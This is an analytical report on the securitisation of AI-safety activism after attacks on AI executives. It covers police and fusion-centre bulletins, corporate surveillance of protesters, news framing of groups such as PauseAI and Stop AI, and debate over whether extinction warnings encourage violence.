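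These documents are better evidence of what analysts thought than of what police did. Officers may have attended a planning meeting because of the Philadelphia bulletin, or nobody may have read it. None of the accounts links an arrest or a police visit to one of the bulletins, but the leaked documents might not have recorded such a link. Reporters also chose what to quote from a large collection, and they had good reason to pick the most troubling passages. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a warning ever prevented an attack.

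### Memorandum 7 and the counterterrorism strategy

Critics often connect the bulletins to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump issued on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In the memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), Trump ordered the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate and disrupt the people and organisations behind political violence, including their funders. He named "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the "common threads" of that violence. He also told the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to organisations that coordinate such violence.

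The memorandum does not mention technology or AI, but it could still cover an opponent of AI who writes for an anti-capitalist blog like the one in Philadelphia. The attorney general's guidance must also list "politically motivated terrorist acts", and Trump's examples include trespass and civil disorder. These examples matter more to AI-safety activists because members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

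A presidential memorandum cannot change the criminal law, though. The section of Trump's memorandum on naming terrorist groups refers to the statutory definition of domestic terrorism, and sitting in a doorway does not meet that definition. The activists might still face a terrorism investigation, which can burden a small group even if prosecutors never bring a charge.

There is some evidence that local police adopt the White House's language. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) describes a bulletin that a Florida fusion centre sent a month after Trump declared the anti-fascist movement a terrorist organisation. The centre cited right-wing social-media accounts, called the National Lawyers Guild the movement's "legal representative", and warned that protesters wore inflatable animal costumes to "soften their image". Brendan McQuade, who studies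 fusion centres at the University of Southern Maine, told Sledge that the centre was responding to an "incentive structure" set by the president. A White House spokesperson described the approach as a new strategy against organised political violence.

The link to the memorandum is much weaker for the bulletins about AI. The Philadelphia analysts wrote theirs ten weeks after the memorandum, but the Intercept does not report that they cited it. The memorandum may have encouraged such bulletins, but fusion centers had already been warning police about Black Lives Matter and pipeline protesters for years. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologised because a state agency had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

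The administration's counterterrorism strategy followed in May 2026. According to PBS, it names three main threats: drug traffickers and transnational gangs, "legacy" Islamist terrorists, and violent left-wing extremists. Arnold & Porter's *America First Counterterrorism* (2026), a law firm's analysis for its clients, reports that the government plans to "map" the left-wing groups and identify their members before they act. The strategy contains a pledge that nobody will "weaponize" these powers for partisan purposes. The firm expects legal challenges, because American courts have limited the domestic use of national-security powers when they affect free speech or association. The firm also warns that watchlists and sanctions can harm people who have not been charged with a crime. Its summary of the domestic targets lists anti-fascists and "radically pro-transgender" ideologies, but not opponents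 of technology.

Two months later, federal officials did name them. According to The Intercept (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced on 16 July that the United States would deny visas to members of "Far-Left Terrorist and other aligned groups" who had supported terrorism or violent crime. In *Leak*, Klippenstein published talking points for the same event, in which diplomats were to describe a "concerning convergence" between violent far-left networks and others, including "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements".

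Lubrano's research on anarchist sabotage gives some support to that claim, and any fair reading of "militant" would exclude PauseAI, but "aligned" is vaguer. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, and a foreign volunteer planning to attend a protest in Washington could reasonably wonder how a visa officer would interpret the word.

The FBI's list of extremist tactics also seems to be growing. Stellmacher (2026) reports in *FBI Report Describes Graffiti as a Tactic of "Anarchist Violent Extremists"* that the bureau now includes graffiti and "making claims" against businesses or governments.

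### Company security

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists activism as a threat in a job advertisement. The person hired as its *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* would track "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, insider risk" and attacks by foreign states. The job covers risks to the whole company, such as those to travel and operations, while a separate team assesses individuals who might harm staff. There is an innocent reason to include activism, since a march can close a street or block an entrance. But the advertisement does not limit the word to unlawful or violent activism, so an analyst going by the list alone would have no reason to leave out peaceful groups.

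The reporter Daniel Boguslaw found a second advertisement, for a specialist who would also "investigate" such threats and research "specific threats, actors, and events". He concluded in *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development.

Part of his evidence was a podcast interview with Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre. Ellison said that Samdesk, which sells alerts about unfolding events, gave his team an hour's warning that protesters had changed their start time. Staff then took a visiting executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. This is weak evidence of surveillance, because Anthropic needed to know where and when the protest would start, and nothing in the story suggests that it recorded who took part.

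Anthropic's "person-of-interest process" is more intrusive because it follows individuals. The company told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to "catch escalation patterns early". According to the *Journal*, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. That suggests the process can identify the right people, but judging how often it is wrong would require knowing how many others the company tracked.

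Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, after the science-fiction idea of punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. The comparison is unfair to the general practice, since protecting staff means acting before anyone attacks them. It better fits the case of a user who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but, citing company policy, refused to show them the messages. He later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that police neither arrested nor charged him.

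Reporting a message like that seems reasonable. Withholding the message itself protected the user's privacy in one sense, but it left police to rely on the company's account, in which he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". He was a customer, and neither article connects him to an activist group, so the case has little to do with the surveillance of dissent.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's questions. It has not publicly explained what makes someone a person of interest, whether regularly attending protests would be enough, or how long it keeps its records.

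Other companies can buy similar monitoring. In an earlier article, Boguslaw (2026) reported that RANE, a corporate intelligence firm, had offered a federal energy regulator an assessment of "anti-technology sector sentiment" in March 2025. In a 2026 webinar, RANE's analysts reviewed protests by artists, unions, environmentalists and laid-off workers, and said that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of "violent extremism". Kroll, a larger firm, advertises intelligence on "activism" and "labor tensions" to data-centre operators. Liferaft, which monitors social media, analysed thousands of posts and warned of a shift from "personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric", though any successful campaign coordinates what its supporters say. These firms also have a commercial reason to make opposition look dangerous.

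Companies and police may soon share more information. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as the government already does for dams and hospitals. The group based its case on the risk of attacks on AI systems and on other industries' dependence on a few models, not on protest. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* says the benefits of designation are mostly help with cybersecurity but include tailored, real-time threat intelligence.

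*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed sources who expect the designation to be used largely to surveil critics. "Largely" seems too strong given that list of benefits. But Gripp defended the Philadelphia center's work partly as a service to businesses and critical infrastructure, so the intelligence on offer could well include such bulletins. *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* (GovCIO Media & Research) reports that an official at the federal cybersecurity agency has resisted designating AI itself as critical infrastructure, but accepts that data centres are probably critical.

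### How a category widens from attackers to protesters

Scholars use the word *securitisation* for treating a political dispute as a security threat, to be handled by police and intelligence services. It doesn't require anyone to decide that protesters are terrorists. A series of smaller decisions can have the same effect, and each of them can look sensible:

1. Someone commits or threatens violence and gives a reason, such as "No data centers".
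2. Analysts name the threat after the reason instead of the act. "People who shoot at officials' homes" would be a small group, whereas "anti-tech extremists" invites the question of who else is anti-tech.
3. They look for early signs. Real preparations are secret and rare, so they list things that are easier to see, such as angry posts, calls for boycotts and complaints about bills.
4. Officers elsewhere receive the list and report what they find. Most of it is lawful, because most opposition is lawful.
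5. Other analysts read those reports as evidence that the threat is growing, and security firms and their clients add "activism" to their own lists.

No published document shows one case going through all five steps. The order can also vary. For example, the Philadelphia analysts drew up their indicators before anyone shot at the councilman's house. The documents contain examples of every step except the last half of the fourth and the first half of the fifth, in which officers send back reports of lawful activity and those reports are treated as proof of danger. Showing that this happens would require the reports themselves.

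An agency can interrupt the process at the third step. Drilled, a climate-news outlet, obtained a DHS document that lists opposition to oil and gas projects among the motives of violent extremists. In the fine print, DHS presumes that Americans who voice the same opinions are acting on their own and exercising their constitutional rights, unless specific facts suggest that a violent or foreign group directs them. An officer who followed that rule would have no reason to report a complaint about an electricity bill. Reynolds still thought the document conflated dissent with terrorism, and officers could easily ignore the fine print.

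### The arguments for and against monitoring

The case for some monitoring is strong. Somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's home, and five days later a man carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by The Currency, he told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He might have been delusional, dangerous or sincerely trying to help, and a guard who knew his history would have been better able to judge which.

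Employers also have a duty to protect their staff. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Standard* that AI companies could face significant liability if they kept quiet about a threat and someone carried it out. He added that as the companies become more hated, they come under more pressure to report people who "shouldn't be targeted at all".

Lubrano's work supports looking at online communities as well as individuals. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, he said that calling recent attackers lone wolves was "not that accurate", because they are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". If he is right, waiting until someone buys a weapon means missing the period when others might have noticed a change in him. But Moreno-Gama's digital ecosystem included PauseAI's public server, where nearly everyone else was presumably harmless.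 Lubrano's point therefore supports responding to threats on such a server much more strongly than it supports keeping files on everyone who uses it.

The main argument against broad monitoring is that it discourages lawful speech. A tenant who wants to complain about a data centre may stay at home if she thinks the police will report on the meeting. This harm is hard to measure because people who stay away leave no record. Hetznecker presented it as a fear, not something he had seen. The harm matters most for people with more to lose, such as immigrants on temporary visas or employees of AI companies.

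Some experts warn, according to Computing, that aggressive policing of activists could deepen distrust of the authorities among people who already distrust Silicon Valley. The bulletins cannot show whether such policing would make violence more likely. Distrust is a more immediate problem because police depend on activists for information. A volunteer moderator is more likely than a fusion center to notice when a regular user starts talking about killing someone. PauseAI stopped deleting Moreno-Gama's messages when it realised that investigators might want them. A moderator who expected the police to treat the whole server as suspect would have less reason to call them.

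## How news media, commentators and AI companies describe the activists

Most people who have heard of AI-safety activists know them from the news, not from fusion center bulletins. Researchers have found that news coverage of protests is often unflattering to the protesters.

### The protest paradigm

The *protest paradigm* is the tendency of news reports to focus more on disruption and odd behaviour at protests than on what the protesters want. The media scholars Chan and Lee described the pattern in 1984, and McLeod and Hertog named it in 1992. Gruber summarises the habits involved in *Troublemakers in the streets?* (2021), a doctoral thesis on British newspapers. Reporters fit a protest into a familiar story, such as a riot or a freak show, and rely on officials for facts and definitions. They also imply that the public disagrees with the protesters, often by interviewing bystanders.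 Bystanders are a poor sample of the public because anyone who strongly agreed with the protesters might have joined in.

Some scholars attribute negative coverage of protests to deadlines, because reporters with little time rely on familiar stories and quotes from police. Others think media companies protect the advertisers and powerful people they depend on. AI protests should be covered like any others if deadlines are the cause, but if dependence is the cause, coverage should be most negative at outlets with ties to AI companies.

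Of the 52 studies Gruber reviewed, 32 supported the paradigm, 12 partly supported it and eight contradicted it. These results are hard to combine because the researchers measured different things. Half counted unfavourable features like those above, while others checked whether an article covered the event or the underlying issue, or whether its tone was hostile. Many studies covered only one protest, often a radical one, which probably made hostile coverage easier to find.

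Gruber's own study used every article he could find about domestic protests in eight national newspapers between 1992 and 2017, a total of 27,496. He analysed 500 randomly chosen articles by hand, recording features such as whom each one blamed and what it presented as the danger. He used a statistical method to group the features that tended to occur together into seven frames, then used software to search for those frames in the remaining articles. Four frames undermine protesters, for example by treating them as troublemakers or a nuisance. Two support them and one is neutral.

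Most articles used an undermining frame throughout the period, but a growing number used a supportive one, sometimes alongside an undermining one. Violent protests got more hostile coverage than peaceful ones. Tabloids were less supportive than broadsheets, and later articles about a protest were more likely to be supportive than earlier ones.

The subject of a protest also affects how it is covered. American newspapers have been harsher on protests against racism than on protests about health or the environment, which AI-safety protests resemble more closely. Mosallaei and Porpora (2024) found in *Image-Text Congruency in Legacy Press Coverage of Iran's 2019 Bloody November* that six Western news outlets supported Iranian protesters in their text, though their pictures did not match it. Journalists can evidently depart from the paradigm, at least when the protesters oppose a foreign government.

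Most demonstrations get no mainstream coverage, and Gruber cites research showing that conflict improves a protest's chances of getting it. This puts a group like PauseAI, which refuses to break the law, at a disadvantage, because a small protest with signs is less newsworthy than one where police drag people out of a lobby.

Nobody appears to have applied these methods to coverage of AI protests. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) studies how news media around the world portray AI itself, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies online communities opposed to AI, including their toxic posts and the tools they build against data scraping. A suitable method exists. *Measuring the Protest Paradigm* tests two automated ways of detecting the pattern in 25 years of newswire reports from Latin America and southern Europe.

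On 10 August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Wilkins (2026) covered it for Futurism under the headline *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The headline and summary described how the students got in and how they left, but gave no detail about their demands beyond "protesting AI".

A month earlier, Gizmodo ran a story by Dellinger (2026) under the headline *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ as Execs Increasingly Fear for Their Lives*. The headline made a protest sound like a death threat to executives, but Dellinger explains in his second paragraph that the bags "weren't a threat". Two groups that oppose large technology companies had reportedly put them there to protest against OpenAI's work for the Department of Defense, along with a banner naming children killed when an American bomb hit an Iranian school.

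There are also counterexamples. KQED's report on the October walkout had the protesters' own demand, "Freeze AI Now", in its headline.

### Coverage of the attack on Altman's home

The protest paradigm is a poor test of the April 2026 coverage because the reports were about a firebombing, and crime reports have good reason to concentrate on the crime and quote the police. It is more useful to look at how reporters described the movement around the suspect. The articles below were chosen to illustrate differences in those descriptions, so they cannot show how common any label was.

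On 13 April, Fortune's website carried one of the more careful reports, an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi, under a headline calling the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The word "doomer" does not appear in the story, which quotes a condemnation from the Future of Life Institute and reports PauseAI's statement that the suspect had no role in the group.

The headline of Duffy's article for CNN also differs from its text. The headline refers to "a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement", which suggests that the attacker came from inside the movement. In the text, Duffy described the recent attacks as the work of a fringe and explained that anyone could join PauseAI's Discord server. The Verge, by contrast, put the context at the top of Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, in a subheading that begins "The vast majority of AI resistance is nonviolent".

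Other outlets avoided labelling anyone. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) quoted Altman. eWeek's headline, *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, described the suspect's belief. The article named PauseAI's server but included the group's statement that he had no formal role. By July, ABC7 San Francisco's headline on the case mentioned only the accusation and the court appearance.

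A *Washington Post* story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, named neither PauseAI nor Stop AI. This avoided linking them to the attack, but readers also didn't learn that both groups had condemned it. The term "AI backlash" is vague, since it covers both violence and complaints about electricity bills.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published on the day of the attack, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible".

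Commentators were less careful than reporters. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, technology investor Garry Tan called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member" who "held six community roles". Tan blamed the attack on an ideology "backed by billions". Dossier, a commentary site, described "AI Doomers" as a single "well-funded and pedigreed coalition" and wrote that the most important question "isn't who threw the bottle".

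Tan's claim that Moreno-Gama had six roles seems to contradict PauseAI's statement that he had none, but both could be accurate. On Discord, "roles" are labels attached to an account, and many servers let users pick their own. If Tan meant those roles, they are not evidence that PauseAI gave Moreno-Gama any responsibility. Tan also alleges that PauseAI's moderators once deleted another user's warning about violent rhetoric instead of acting on it. This would be a more serious criticism if true, and PauseAI's statement does not address it.

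### Two articles compared

*The rise of anti-tech terrorism* (Bokhari, 2026), published in *The Spectator* in June, is the clearest example of an article that treats the attacks as one wave. It groups together the Indianapolis shooting, arson against Tesla, the Zizians, the attack on Altman's home and a man in Illinois accused of threatening to murder a data-centre developer. Bokhari concedes that "seemingly nothing" connects such people except hostility to technology companies and their owners, and he calls the phenomenon "a mood". That description is so broad that it applies to some degree to anyone who dislikes a technology company.

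Some of the connections Bokhari draws are weak. He suggests that the Zizians reasoned from "machines may kill us all" to "therefore we may kill", but the known motives for the killings do not support this. His best evidence for a link between the cases is the admiration for Luigi Mangione. He cites online comments from a Californian lawsuit which proposed that a data-centre developer's chief executive should meet the same fate as Brian Thompson. Moreno-Gama had also talked about "Luigi-ing" executives. But Thompson ran a health insurer, so this admiration suggests hatred of executives more than hatred of technology.

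In a Fortune article on 15 April, Goldman explains that PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are separate. Elmore told her "I kicked them out" about Stop AI's founders, who wanted to break the law. Goldman reports that Kirchner allegedly assaulted a colleague and that police jailed Reichstadter in December for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI, and she quotes Weiss-Blatt's criticism at length. But she attributes each act to a particular person, so readers can think badly of Kirchner without blaming PauseAI for the alleged assault.

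Even Goldman's headline calls them "anti-AI groups", which is inaccurate for PauseAI, since it opposes only frontier systems.

| Article | Label in the headline | Activist groups named | Quotes a condemnation by a campaign group | Forum user or member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lozano and Oyekanmi | "AI doomer" | PauseAI | Yes | Distinguishes them |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "AI backlash" | Neither | No | Not discussed |
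| Feiner | None | PauseAI | Yes | Distinguishes them |
| Goldman | "Anti-AI groups" | PauseAI, Stop AI | Yes | Distinguishes them |
| Duffy | "Anti-AI movement" | PauseAI, Stop AI | Yes | Distinguishes them |
| Tan | "AI Doomerism" | PauseAI, Stop AI | No | Calls him a member |
| Bokhari | "Anti-tech terrorism" | Neither | No | Not discussed |

In this selection, every news report that discusses PauseAI distinguishes between using its forum and belonging to the group. The harshest labels came from headlines and opinion writers.

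### What the industry and its allies said

In a blog post on the afternoon of the attack, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that much of the criticism of his industry came from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes". He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but did not blame AI-safety groups. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he called *The New Yorker*'s profile of him "incendiary" and added that "words have power too". Feiner reports that he later withdrew "incendiary" as "a bad word choice".

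OpenAI's official statement was also restrained. The company said there was no place for violence against anyone, whichever "side of the debate they belong to", which covers its critics as well as its staff. It called robust debate part of a healthy democracy.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and former technology investor, was much less restrained. He wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". In the fuller version that Feiner quotes, he called the attack "the logical outcome" of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said it wasn't enough for them to reply that they condemned it. Whether or not such arguments lead to violence, a group whose condemnations don't count can do little in response except give up its view. Ron Arnold's early writing on eco-terrorism put environmental groups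 in much the same position.

Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney prosecuting Moreno-Gama, urged the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not name a group.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told *The San Francisco Standard* on 14 April that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Fortune (2026) quotes him as adding, "This is not fun and games." Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, reports that Lehane linked the attack to "the Doomers" and what he saw as their "dark view of humanity". On his blog, the technology writer Om Malik accused Lehane of blaming others, as he said political operatives always do (om.co, 2026).

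Lehane's colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also objected. He wrote on X that the violence was terrible and that "a small number of bad actors" may have encouraged it, but that it was "bad for the public discourse to lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'". Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks. He now believed Lehane had been clear that people had legitimate reasons to question AI and that OpenAI should be honest about its benefits. Lehane's position was evidently more moderate than the short quotations suggest.

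Elon Musk, a rival and frequent critic of Altman, agreed with a post on X that said violence was unacceptable, however much the poster disliked Altman. Feiner does not report Musk blaming anyone else.

Not everyone on the AI-safety side treated the criticism as a smear. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told the *Post* that it was wrong to blame the AI-safety community. But he also said that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

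Several journalists pointed out that the industry had been using apocalyptic language for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo called the executives themselves "doomers". Anyone who blames the activists for saying AI could kill everyone therefore has to explain why the same warning from a chief executive is different, although the executives' use of this language doesn't show that it is harmless.

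Altman presents the danger as a reason for his company to build AI carefully, while PauseAI presents it as a reason for him to stop. A frightened reader may be more likely to see him as an enemy after reading PauseAI's version.

### "Luddite", "cult" and "doomer"

The oldest of these insults is "Luddite". In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Musk was running a car company and a rocket company at the time, so the word clearly no longer meant opposing technology in general. As Lubrano pointed out to Goldman, the word also misrepresents the original Luddites.

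Marc Andreessen, a billionaire technology investor, helped to popularise the cult accusation when he wrote in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult". Johnston later collected attacks from X that included the phrase "doomer cult". Bokhari applies "cult" only to the Zizians, a small, isolated circle for which the word is at least arguable.

"Doomer" earlier meant someone who expects society to collapse, for example when oil runs out. The word became common in business news in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described Andreessen's anger at the "doomer" movement. An article from the University of Edinburgh used the heading "Boomers vs Doomers" for the factions in the dispute. In this context, "doomers" referred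 to board members and researchers rather than protesters.

Reporters at first put "doomer" in quotation marks and attributed it to others. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, wrote of a camp "often dubbed 'doomers'", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) referred to those Andreessen "calls the 'doomers'". Fortune's April 2026 headline used the word without quotation marks. The word now described both company directors who thought OpenAI was moving too fast and a man accused of trying to murder its chief executive, so readers who know it from one context may carry its meaning into the other.

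The industry's supporters have also used heated language. In his October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen called trust and safety measures the "enemy" and wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, which he called "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone" in a passage Tan quotes. Each side believes the other's policy will kill people, and neither statement calls for violence, so if Stop AI's wording is evidence of extremism, Andreessen's should be too.

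Opponents of AI also use insults. *Anti-AI in the Wild* lists "AI bros" for people who promote AI and "cogsucker" for people attached to chatbots. These words may make discussion worse, but they don't associate anyone with terrorism.

### Commercial interest and fear

AI companies gain if the public dismisses their critics. Wright reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes candidates who favour certain AI regulations. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and supported an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. When Lehane spoke, 46% of voters held a negative view of AI, according to a poll that Fortune cited.

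OpenAI's conflict with nonprofits began well before the attack. In 2025 it sent subpoenas to several groups that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was influencing them. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI-safety nonprofit, as saying the aim was to "silence critics". OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk at the time, so it may have had a genuine legal reason for the subpoenas. But Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and thought he might be risking his career by saying so.

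Fear or anger is as plausible a motive as financial interest for what AI company staff say about activists. According to Duffy, OpenAI has long encouraged employees to take off their badges before leaving the office. Then, within five months, they faced an alleged threat from Stop AI's co-founder and an attack on their chief executive's home.

Journalists have interests too, and some disclose them, though these interests don't make what they write false. The *Post* noted in its report on the attack that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) argues that calling protests extreme is "a shortcut to silencing critics", a predictable view for a socialist magazine that distrusts big companies.

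A more useful test than motive is whether an accuser criticises particular statements or anyone who wants regulation. Tan does both. He objects to specific remarks by activists and writers, some of which are hard to defend. He also blames politicians for giving the risk of extinction "hearings and formal response", which he thinks gave the fringe credibility. Congressional hearings are the kind of lawful outlet that peaceful campaigners ask for.

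## The argument that warnings of extinction lead to violence

Tan and Krishnan blamed the attack on Altman's home on the belief that AI will kill everyone. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had been worried about such violence since well before the attack. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber". She gave her reasons a year later in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, after Sam Kirchner's alleged threats had put OpenAI's offices into lockdown. She doesn't number her steps, but the argument is roughly this:

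1. Activists say that AI will probably kill everyone soon.
2. Someone who believes this may conclude that violence is justified.
3. Among many believers, a few will act.
4. The people giving the warnings can foresee this.
5. They therefore share responsibility for the violence and should speak differently.

None of these steps requires a group to have encouraged an attack.

### "Everyone" and "soon"

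Activists predict extinction with varying confidence. Stop AI's slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All". PauseAI is less certain and accepts that developers may one day make frontier systems safe. Yudkowsky is among the most confident, and has written that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone will die.

The belief that catastrophe will come soon probably matters more than the belief that it will kill everyone. Someone who expects it in thirty years has time for several elections, but someone who expects it in two may see little use in Irreplaceable's plan for federal rules by 2030. Discussing arrests for civil disobedience on a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said a criminal record didn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". The same reasoning would make a murder charge less frightening too. Even so, expecting catastrophe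 soon doesn't make most people violent. Laiba Rehman, who thinks AI could end humanity within two years, responded by volunteering for PauseAI.

Some of the remarks Techdirt collected go well beyond prediction. In September 2024 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Weiss-Blatt is right to find this claim about what developers deserve alarming. It is evidence against Reichstadter, but it doesn't discredit everyone who thinks AI could cause extinction.

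### Whether the belief justifies violence

If AI might cause human extinction, simple arithmetic can seem to justify violence. About eight billion people are alive, so if killing one executive lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average. Weiss-Blatt quotes an essay on rationalist cults that calls such thinking "apocalyptic consequentialism".

The same arithmetic can also count against the murder. If it *raised* the chance of extinction by one in a million, perhaps by turning governments against a treaty, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average in addition to the victim's. High stakes make the effects of an act more important, but they don't determine whether those effects are good.

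Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after the attack, argues that violence would not have good results. He says a ban on superintelligent AI has to hold everywhere, because a system built in one country could kill people in all the others. Ruining one company would only leave more chips for its rivals. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. Yudkowsky adds that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

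Others argued that violence would harm the cause. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, wrote that killing for a cause makes leaders who support it feel like "cowards caving to terrorists", according to The AI Daily Brief. *You can't trust violence* (2026), by an advocate of reducing AI risk, predicted that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. It also predicted that terrorism would turn AI into a security matter, making public oversight and international cooperation harder.

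Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought he had misjudged how an attacker reasons. He compares attacking AI companies to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, an act that has no connection to its goal. One reader replied that Altman does have some influence on the race to build AI, so an attacker might hope to gain time by removing him. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten everyone else in the industry. Moreno-Gama wrote of having to "lead by example" in the document he was allegedly carrying, and that fits the second suggestion.

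Because companies can replace an executive, attacking one is a poor way to gain time. This argument is weaker against someone who wants to frighten the industry, since enough attacks might make replacements hard to find. Yudkowsky therefore also needs his claim that violence loses the support of the public and politicians, which any treaty would depend on.

Tan makes a different objection, about Yudkowsky's reply to a journalist who asked why he wasn't attacking data centres. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone who read a headline saying he had done so would think AI had been stopped. Tan points out that this is not the same as saying violence is wrong. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did call such violence "immoral even if it were effective".

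Tan has a point, because people who object to violence only on practical grounds have no reason to object once they believe it would work. Moreno-Gama's objections in his January interview were mostly practical. Yudkowsky deliberately gave a practical reply because he expected that a moral one wouldn't persuade some people. He also wrote that Altman should have nothing to fear except the law. But a movement that argued against violence only on practical grounds would depend on every frightened supporter judging the effects of violence correctly.

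The moral and practical replies are also less separate than Tan suggests. Most people accept that someone may use force to stop a killer if the danger is immediate, nothing milder would work and the force has a reasonable chance of success. An attack on an AI executive fails these conditions if the danger is some way off, lawful campaigning is still possible and his company would carry on without him. The attack's futility is then part of why it is wrong, even for someone who believes he is defending humanity.

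This suggests that the belief that nothing lawful can stop AI from killing everyone is more dangerous than the belief that it could. In *Beyond Misuse* (2026), a theoretical article on AI and political violence, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage similarly argues that a person could get from mainstream AI-safety writing to violence without distorting that writing, just by adding the premise that institutional channels are closed. Activists who tell people that politics has already failed supply that premise, while those who ask people to write to Congress implicitly deny it.

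### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Critics who think the warnings already contain a call for violence usually cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He proposed shutting down all large clusters of AI chips, limiting the computing power anyone could use for training, tracking every chip sold, and immediately making multinational agreements to keep the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreements built a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted them to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

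Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Yudkowsky complains that opponents have since misquoted him as calling for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres.

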